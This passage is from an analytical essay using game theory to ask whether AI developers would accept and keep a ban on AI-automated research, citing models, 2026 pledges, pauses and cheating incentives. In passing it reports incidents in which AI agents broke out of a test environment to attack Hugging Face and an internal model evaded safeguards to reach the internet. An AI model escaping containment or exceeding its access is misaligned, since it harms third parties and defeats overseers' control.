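- racing is worth *q* − 7(1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 7

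A developer that holds back gains 3 if the rest also hold back and loses 2 if they race. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when 5*q* is 2 or more, so a developer restrains itself only if it thinks the rest are at least 40% likely to do the same. This threshold falls as the disaster gets worse, from 79% at *L* = 45 to 14% at *L* = 80.

With more rivals, the same threshold is much harder to meet. Suppose a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the outcome by racing. If the developer thinks each is 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, which is just enough. If it thinks each is 75% likely to hold back, the chance is 0.32, and it races. Five developers could therefore all want restraint and consider each other fairly trustworthy, but still race.

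If racing carries a modest expected penalty of 1, the threshold at *L* = 60 falls from 40% to 20%, and 75% trust in each of four rivals is more than enough to meet it. A weak ban might therefore be worth having among developers who greatly fear a disaster, even though it only makes developers poorer in the prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models the role of trust in a race that unfolds over time. Each of two firms can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. Each also suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

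In one numerical example, the formulas put the boundaries between low, moderate and high trust at only about 9% and 17%. Both are far below 40% because, in this example, racing forever makes disaster certain, while stopping removes all further danger. Even so, each firm would like to stop second and have a short lead, much as in the game of chicken. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make this worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof.

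The calculation with four rivals assumed that they decide independently. If all four instead based their decisions on the same event, such as the signing of a law, they would tend to hold back together or race together. A developer who is 75% confident that each rival will hold back could then put the chance that all four do at close to 75%, instead of 32%. A shared signal like this can therefore make restraint rational without changing anyone's payoffs.

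### Why "none" may be easier to agree on than a number

Schelling explained how people coordinate when they cannot bargain. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers are *focal points*, choices that stand out so clearly that each person expects the other to expect them.

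He thought limits in war worked the same way. The two sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield largely without a formal bargain. They might have allowed gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, but many similar rules would have been about as reasonable. Because "no gas" had no such close alternatives, each side could guess that the other would accept that limit if it accepted any.

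A waiting period for new AI models has the same weakness as a rule allowing "some gas" in war, because no particular limit is the obvious one. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days and Anthropic is trying 14, but a developer could defend 30 or 120 equally well, and each would favour the number that suits its release schedule. A flat ban leaves no number to negotiate, and a single breach is enough to break it.

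Even a total ban has to specify what it bans. Full recursive self-improvement and all AI help in building AI are both fairly clear targets. A ban on AI-led research would have to define "led", and rivals could easily disagree with the ratings behind Anthropic's figure of 26%.

A simple rule that forbids more also makes mutual restraint less valuable to developers. Suppose a complete ban slowed them so much that mutual restraint was worth 2 instead of 4. At *L* = 60, each would then need to be 67% sure that the others would hold back, instead of 40%. The simpler rule would be worthwhile only if its clarity raised their confidence by that much. A focal point, like any coordination device, is enough to secure restraint only in an assurance game.

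### Whether losing is worse than a disaster

Researchers have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013, but they disagree about which game best describes the developers' situation. Much of the disagreement comes from how bad they consider a disaster to be compared with a rival's victory.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

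The model shows why competitors give up safety, but it is little help in judging whether they would accept a ban, because no team in it can decline to race and no team considers a disaster worse than losing to a hated rival.

Some models leave the disaster out of the players' payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the race between states a prisoner's dilemma because each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone loses by this measure. But if the multiple is below 1, two states that advance equally both gain, so by the formula alone they would prefer the race to a mutual pause, and Premise 1 fails. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the multiple is above 1, meaning that each state minds its rival's progress more than it values equal progress of its own.

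In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same assumptions as people who favour racing but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and the undermining of liberal democracy. States that put survival first should therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

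However, a decisive advantage also makes winning worth more. In the model of A and B, doubling the value of a lead to 20 raises the *L* at which the assurance game starts from 40 to about 107. Their conclusion follows only if the dangers grow faster than the value of winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters most in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma the opponent would race anyway.

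*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would each choose to pause, allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. A race in the model carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers both thresholds.

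In this model, states give up little if they both pause, because one of them still wins the full prize safely. The pause affects only who wins. They would give up more under a ban that slows everyone down, so they would need a greater fear of disaster to accept it. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

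### More competitors, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. Suppose that enmity is at its maximum, that the largest possible difference in capability gives as much advantage as abandoning all safety, and that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The probability of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0% and 60%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams then make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

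In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds a similar effect in a model of AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A company that speeds up improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months until AI surpasses human experts | Probability of catastrophe |
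|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

By Gan's formula, each of three companies has an expected payoff more than three times as large under the common rule as in the race, so premise 1 holds. But a voluntary pledge would fail, because each company would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down. The companies face this prisoner's dilemma despite a 75% chance of catastrophe, because each would lose only its own stake in the industry if a catastrophe happened.

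The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three companies would spend 50% on research. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the low case in the paper, no rule could raise a company's expected payoff by more than a third. The effect of extra companies also depends on holding the industry's total danger fixed at any given level of research. If each new company adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

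Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. With two fully hostile teams and the same importance of capability as before, the probability of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues rises from 50% to 67% once everyone knows everyone's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory. Developers would learn where their rivals stand from the inspections that a ban requires. If the ban later broke down, that knowledge could make the race worse among closely matched developers.

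### Rivals that respond to each other

In most of these models, each party chooses once, but real developers choose repeatedly and react to what others have done, which can make restraint possible without a law.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, models a population of developers who must complete many rounds of work to win. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance more slowly than unsafe ones, who risk suffering a disaster themselves. More successful strategies spread through the population. At low risk, unsafe development is both the common choice and the better one for the group. Developers choose safety without regulation when the risk is high. Regulation is needed only at intermediate risk, where the group would do better with safety but unsafe development still spreads. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds on this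 result.

The prisoner's dilemma between *L* = 5 and *L* = 40 has the same structure as this middle band. But in Han's model, the unsafe developer bears the risk alone. If a disaster affects everyone, most of the harm falls on others, so high risk would deter an unsafe developer less.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development because of early momentum, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk. This supports premise 2 as a description of how people behave,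 though companies have boards, investors and far more time to think.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the strongest theoretical reason to think firms could manage without a ban. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high, a leader would slow down even against a rival that always races. At intermediate levels of danger, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both keep level with safety research.

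As long as the danger is not too high, the firms can pace forever if and only if both prefer pacing to racing. Each keeps to the slower speed because speeding up would set off a permanent race. Premise 1 is then enough for restraint, even if a single round of the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. This requires that the firms can see what their rivals are doing. If they can hide new models for a time, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before the other responds. Racing also remains an equilibrium, so two firms that could pace may never start. A ban could get them to start, even with penalties too small to deter a firm determined to cheat.

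### Leaders and followers

Suppose now that A is ahead of B, rather than level with it, and that each again loses 20 in a disaster. If A has an 80% chance of winning the race, it expects 8 − 4 = 4 from racing, the same as it gets from a ban that leaves the two equal. B expects 2 − 4 = −2 from racing, so it would prefer the ban. If A's chance of winning is above 80%, A prefers to race.

A ban might instead freeze A's lead. Suppose B could use AI researchers to catch up, so that an open race is still worth 1 to each developer. A ban divides the same total of 8 into 6.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Both still gain from the ban, but A gains 5.5 and B only 0.5. B would oppose the ban if its share fell below 1. A follower might reasonably suspect that a leader calling for restraint wants to lock in its position, even if the leader also fears a disaster.

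The leader is often more willing to pause than the follower. Suppose, in Roussel and colleagues' model, that an otherwise winner-takes-all race has little uncertainty and that the leading state would win 88% of the time if both paused. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the follower races to overtake it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a weak or only moderately hostile follower refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile follower close behind may risk cutting corners to gain the lead.

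A follower may also hope that the leader will pause alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two countries and puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80% if both race. The probability falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and to 27% if both do. By joining the pause, the follower would lower the probability by only two percentage points and lose a year in which to catch up.

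A leader that wants to pause for more than 12 months, however, needs the follower to pause too, because it would be overtaken if it stopped alone. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7%, assuming that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the follower's development also runs its full course, the probability is 79%, hardly better than in a race. A leader would need to know which assumption is right before giving up much to get the follower's agreement.

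A leader could also offer the follower something in return for agreeing to a ban. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain like the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not build weapons. The follower gives up a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by ending it. But when being ahead brings large rewards, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is nearly level would presumably rather try to win, and one that is far behind has little to offer.

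Sharing the frontier research itself would go further. Gan calculates that if every company published its findings about capability at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But the leader would have to give up its lead, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

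## What AI companies have said and done about slowing together

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI company is cautious or reckless, because both kinds can say they favour restraint. What the companies said and did in 2026 gives some evidence. Several offered to slow down if others did, Meta refused to join them, and a few slowed down on their own for a time.

### Offers with conditions

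Anthropic ended its June report with a conditional offer. If developers had systems for checking whether the others had really stopped, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its frontier rivals "also did so in a verifiable manner". Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, which would specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would do little except change who was ahead. Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that he could see a gas pedal in the car but no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

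Anthropic's position comes close to the first three premises of the argument for a ban. The company would rather that everyone slowed down, expects whoever carries on to "inherit the lead", and thinks stopping alone would not solve the problem. But nobody has built the checking systems it asks for, so its offer does not yet require it to do anything.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement did not commit anyone to using those tools. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but Amodei was the only chief executive among the first twenty names listed.

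John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter because it helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where each developer holds back only if confident that the others will. Signatures from rivals' senior scientists might raise this confidence a little, though most of these scientists do not decide what their employers do.

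In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Limiting the speed of progress would require an agreement among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt to reach one with authoritarian governments. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

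In OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Business Standard reported that the two want common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. They also said that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

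OpenAI's proposal is less definite than Anthropic's. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

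### Why support for pacing is not support for a ban

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling *when* developers build AI above a given level of capability. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also argued that slowing from an extremely fast rate to a somewhat fast one "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". A company could therefore support pacing because it gives up little advantage, and still reject a ban that gives up more.

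Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and presumes that Amodei would still oppose one. Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a general pause suggest that this is right. They are AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and his fear that authoritarian states would get ahead. A pause that bound every country would remove only that last reason.

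If that is right, premise 1 is false for Amodei when the ban covers all frontier development. The model of A and B shows how believing that development can be safe could make the premise false. If a disaster means a loss of 20, each developer gets more from a mutual race than from mutual restraint when the probability of disaster in the race is below 5%. Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", though he thinks making those choices requires a slower pace.

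He is much closer to supporting a ban on full recursive self-improvement, since his speed limits are meant to prevent it. OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable a system becomes rather than how a developer builds it, so a company could automate all its research and stay within the limits. Neither proposal would end the AI-assisted research that companies do now.

### Meta's refusal and Google's releases

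Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. He argued that each company already has reasons to go only as fast as it safely can, because users do not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked rivals to do the same. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he repeated his position later that month.

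Zuckerberg in effect denies premise 2. If customers and courts punish carelessness severely enough, a developer does best by being careful even when its rivals are not, and nobody needs a ban. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but they see the finished product and can't tell how much of the research behind it an AI system did without supervision. Danger can also arise before customers have a chance to refuse a product. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

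Meta's leaders seem to think that recursive self-improvement is dangerous. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, called racing towards it one of the riskiest paths to losing control of powerful models, according to JawaPos' *Zuckerberg Tolak Perlambatan AI Terkoordinasi, Dorong Laboratorium Atur Keamanan Sendiri* (2026). He and Zuckerberg said that Meta would use most of its computing power to serve people instead. Because Meta is so large, the rest could still be enough for a serious research effort. But if Meta does not intend to race towards self-improvement, a narrow ban would hardly affect its plans. Meta may oppose coordination because it distrusts the terms that companies ahead of it would set.

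Views also differ within companies. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Meta's director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the July letter, which asked for tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. About two months later, Zuckerberg said that no joint slowdown was necessary.

Google's conduct is harder to interpret. Its leadership agreed with Amodei in September, by Martin's account, but the company began a run of Gemini 4 releases the next month. The releases are consistent with that agreement if Google only meant that it would slow down along with its rivals, because they had not yet agreed to. They are also what one would expect from a company that had no intention of slowing down.

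### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Cheap talk can help when both sides want the same outcome, but it is unreliable when the speaker gains by misleading the listener. Suppose developer A announces that it will hold back if B does. If A fears a loss of 60 from a disaster, the announcement is true, because A gets 4 by holding back alongside B and only 1 by racing alone. If A fears a loss of only 20, the announcement is false, because A would get 7 by racing alone. A still has a reason to make it, because if B believes it and holds back, A gets 7 instead of the 1 it would get if both raced.

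A *costly signal* is a sacrifice that is worth making for a sincere party but not for a pretender. Persuading B to hold back is worth 6 to the pretender (7 instead of 1). It is worth 11 to the developer that fears a loss of 60 (4 under mutual restraint instead of −7 in a mutual race). If A first gives up something worth between 6 and 11, B can infer that A is sincere. A smaller sacrifice proves little, since a pretender would make it too. Any customers, recruits or good publicity that A gains from the act reduce the size of the sacrifice.

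The argument for a ban does not require companies to be this sincere. An enforced ban would raise the payoff from 1 to 4 even for a company that is lying when it says it would slow down voluntarily, so that company would still have a good reason to want a law.

### What the voluntary steps cost

The main steps AI companies took in 2026 vary a good deal in how much the companies gave up and in how well a wish for good publicity would explain them. Any delay loses a company time it can't recover, even if the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

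| Step | What it cost | Can the company reverse it? | Would a company that wanted only good publicity have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Some of its reputation for caution | Yes, by changing the policy again | No |
| Meta delays Muse | Several months in which the model could have been in use | It can release the model, but not recover the months | Possibly, if an unsafe release seemed likely to cause a scandal |
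| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Research time, at what OpenAI calls a "real competitive cost" | It can resume, but not recover the time | Quite possibly, after a security incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Revenue from a new model | Yes, by releasing it later | Probably, if the model would have embarrassed it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Up to six weeks of its lead, or more if it extends the delay | It can start training, but not recover the time | Perhaps, though a shorter delay might have sufficed |

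Anthropic's policy change in February is the only step in the table that made a company look less cautious. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company interested only in its image would have kept the old pledge at least until it had to act on it. The change fits premise 2 because it means, in effect, that Anthropic will not stop while a close rival continues.

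The February change also shows that a voluntary pledge is not a commitment device, because the company that made it can withdraw it. The same is true of later promises. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei would realize in time that Anthropic couldn't do so, and doubts that he would stop if he did. The February change somewhat supports these doubts, though a company that lacks safeguards for one model might still believe that safe AI is possible.

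OpenAI's pause followed an incident in which an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Later in September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, had argued in mid-September that after the Hugging Face attack, it was simply good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to make their models somewhat less powerful but more reliable. That explains the halted rollout well, since few customers want a model that exceeds its authority, but it explains the pause less well because OpenAI stopped work on most of its capable models rather than repairing a single product.

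In either case, OpenAI did not wait for its rivals, so the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. Companies evidently can pause briefly when continuing looks risky for them too. But none has permanently given up using AI to develop successor systems while rivals continue, which a ban would require.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a wish for restraint, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, given how close together the leading American companies are.

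The pause probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress. Anthropic kept using Claude for research, so the delayed model may start training with better methods. Part of the time went into protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, which protects Anthropic's property as well as the public. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. If that lasts, it could slow Anthropic more than the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but the Associated Press described only a delay in training.

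Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, suggested a much more demanding step. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing. That seems wrong, because a rival could use the model to overtake its maker. But the terms would give the leader's advantage to its competitors, so a company that was only pretending to want a slowdown would be unlikely to accept them. Howard complained that Anthropic had done the opposite. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is only a small step toward his proposal, because the company can still use its best model afterwards.

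### Sincerity, capture or the stock market

One explanation is that the companies mean what they say. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down if its rivals did would keep racing while they raced, make modest sacrifices, and ask for rules and inspections that also applied to it. Anthropic's behaviour fits this fairly well, including the pledge it dropped. Its proposals have also become more specific, from a general offer in June to a proposed waiting period of a set number of days in November. OpenAI's behaviour fits less well because its proposal has no inspector or penalty, though the company did pause its own work.

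Sacks has another explanation, *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors. In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they demanded their preferred regulation first, he wrote, it would show that they had only wanted capture. Critics had made the same charge against the July letter, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

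Sacks's advice is harder to follow than it sounds. A Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), supports him but says Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped for longer than that, Meta might catch up. Sacks also said the companies should stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law, but the column says competitors who discuss how fast each will move have an antitrust problem unless the government takes part. Altman partly accepted the criticism. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

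If the companies were seeking regulatory capture, they would probably propose rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. The Townhall column argues that audits do this because they are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb but startups can't. But the testing Amodei proposed in June would apply only above a threshold of computing power, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), so most startups would be exempt. Meta would be covered, but it could pay for audits more easily than Anthropic could. By the column's own figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic has never had a profitable year.

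A rule can burden a rival in other ways. Amodei wants the government to be able to block or recall unsafe models, but Meta couldn't comply with a recall of an open model that people had already downloaded. He also wants to keep export controls on China, which would slow Chinese competitors while doing little harm to Anthropic. A common speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage, just as the ban described earlier froze A's lead.

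Other parts of his programme do not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The waiting period would apply to new frontier models, so it would slow the leader most and give followers time to catch up. The Townhall column complained that his September essay did not mention product liability. In November he wrote that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from liability and that states should be free to pass stricter rules. A company seeking capture would want protection from lawsuits and a single national rule that it could influence. But an essay does not bind Anthropic either, and its lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

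The remaining explanation is that the companies were managing their reputations around their stock-market listings. In June the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus said that Anthropic, with its listing in mind, wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. If so, the companies would make statements that commit them to little, set conditions that nobody is likely to meet soon, and do few things that investors would dislike. The June offer fits this closely. A better reputation was also worth money, since Anthropic would later list public backlash against AI as a business risk in its filing.

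AI shares fell in the week of the September calls for a slowdown, so the calls did not obviously please investors. OpenAI also postponed its own listing while it worked on safety, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote the listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay in training eleven days later, too late to affect the price at which the company had sold those shares.

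Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have reacted to other news, such as the cryptography result from unreleased Claude models that Anthropic disclosed the same day. If investors do reward caution, the delay cost Anthropic less than it appears to have, and is weaker evidence of what the company would do if restraint really hurt it.

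A company can have several of these motives at once, and an enforced ban would bind it regardless. Motive matters more while legislators are still writing the rule. A company that cared only about its reputation would prefer a popular ban with weak penalties, and one that sought regulatory capture would prefer a ban with exemptions for itself. A company that wanted mutual restraint would ask for inspections and penalties strong enough to stop its rivals, and would accept being subject to them too.

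## What a developer gains by breaking the ban

A developer can sincerely want a ban and still do better by breaking it. In the model of developers A and B, each gets 4 if both comply and 1 if both race, so both have a reason to sign. But if B complies, A gets 7 by racing in secret. A's wish to avoid a race between them doesn't deter it from cheating, because B keeps complying until it finds out.

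### Greed and fear

Psychologists who study the prisoner's dilemma separate two motives for defection. Defection here means racing while the others hold back, or secretly breaking an agreement one has joined. *Greed* is what a party gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and *fear* is the loss it avoids by defecting when the other defects too. For A, greed amounts to 3 (7 instead of 4) and fear to 4 (1 instead of −3). In the other games A and B might be playing, only one of these motives favours racing.

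| Game | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (a disaster costs each developer 20) | 3 | 4 |
| Assurance game (a disaster costs 60) | −3 | 2 |
| Chicken (a disaster costs 55, and each racer adds the same danger) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A fearful developer needs evidence that its rivals are complying, and the freedom to stop complying if they aren't. That evidence doesn't deter a greedy developer, which can get ahead alone only if its rivals hold back. Deterring it takes a penalty, or something that makes a lead worth less. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 4 by racing if it is certain its rival will race, and 3 if it is certain its rival will comply. Perfect inspection of the rival therefore removes only a quarter of the temptation to race, and penalties have to remove the rest.

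Anthropic has described both motives, greed and fear. In November, Willison (2026) quoted a passage, apparently from the company, about "compute multipliers", techniques that get more out of the same computing power. According to the passage, these techniques "stack" and may accumulate faster as Claude learns to discover them by itself. Greed is a strong motive when a lead can grow this way. As for fear, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei also wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

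Earlier laboratory studies of the dilemma found that greed influenced people more than fear. *Are we more fearful than greedy?* reports an experiment in which the pattern reversed when the losses from cooperating exceeded the gains. If the loss is what a lone complier gives up (4) and the gain is what mutual restraint adds (3), A and B are in the range where fear matters more. The margin by which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection also seems to matter, since people in experiments by the economist Gächter cooperated more when it was wider. For A and B that margin is 3 if the loss from a disaster is 20 and 5 if it is 30. Developers who take the danger more seriously may therefore comply more often even where racing would still leave them better off, though a company has far more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

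### Why the temptation can grow when others comply

With only two developers, A's total temptation is slightly smaller when B complies than when B races. With more developers, the temptation to break the ban is larger when the others comply. Suppose that five developers share the same prizes. If all five race, each can expect 2 from the lead, and if all comply, each gets 1.6, the same four fifths as before. A developer that races alone still gets 10 − 3 = 7, so it gains 5.4 by breaking the ban. If the other four were already racing, it would gain at most 2 by joining them.

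Confidence in one's own safety has a similar effect. If A believes its own research adds no danger, it gains 6 by racing when B complies (10 instead of 4) and 5 when B races (half the lead instead of none). A careful company might well believe this about itself, and could even break the ban with a clear conscience because it thinks a safe developer should lead.

### When the threat of a renewed race is enough

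Suppose A and B choose again every three months. Each complies until it discovers a breach, after which both race permanently. Let *w* be the weight a developer gives to the next period, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth *w* today. *w* is below 1 if managers are impatient or think the competition may end before the next period.

If A breaks the ban and B discovers this after one period, A gains 3 once (7 instead of 4) and then loses 3 in every later period (1 instead of 4). The later losses are worth 3*w*/(1 − *w*) today. They equal or exceed the gain when *w* is at least (7 − 4)/(7 − 1) = 0.5, so a developer that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one will comply even without a legal penalty.

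Slow detection makes compliance much harder to sustain. If B needs four periods to discover the breach, A gets 7 four times before the race resumes, and complying is better only if *w*⁴ is at least 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.84. Since four periods make a year, A must value next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's. A developer that expects someone to win the race within the year would value them less than that.

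These conditions don't include the −3 that a lone complier gets, so fear of that outcome doesn't decide whether restraint can last once each developer expects it. It does affect whether they start complying. Suppose that A must choose between complying until it sees a breach and racing from the outset, and that detection takes one period. At *w* = 0.8, if B complies in the same way, A gets a total of 20 by complying and 11 by racing. If B races from the outset, A gets 1 by complying and 5 by racing. A should therefore comply if it thinks B is at least 31% likely to do so. At *w* = 0.6, that threshold rises to 73%.

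The threat also has to be believable. A renewed race also hurts B, which then gets 1 instead of 4, so A might expect B to give in and return to the ban. If both return to the ban after two periods of racing, *w* must be at least 0.62 instead of 0.5 to deter a breach that B discovers after one period. If they return after a single period, the threat deters no impatient developer.

### A lead that rivals cannot close

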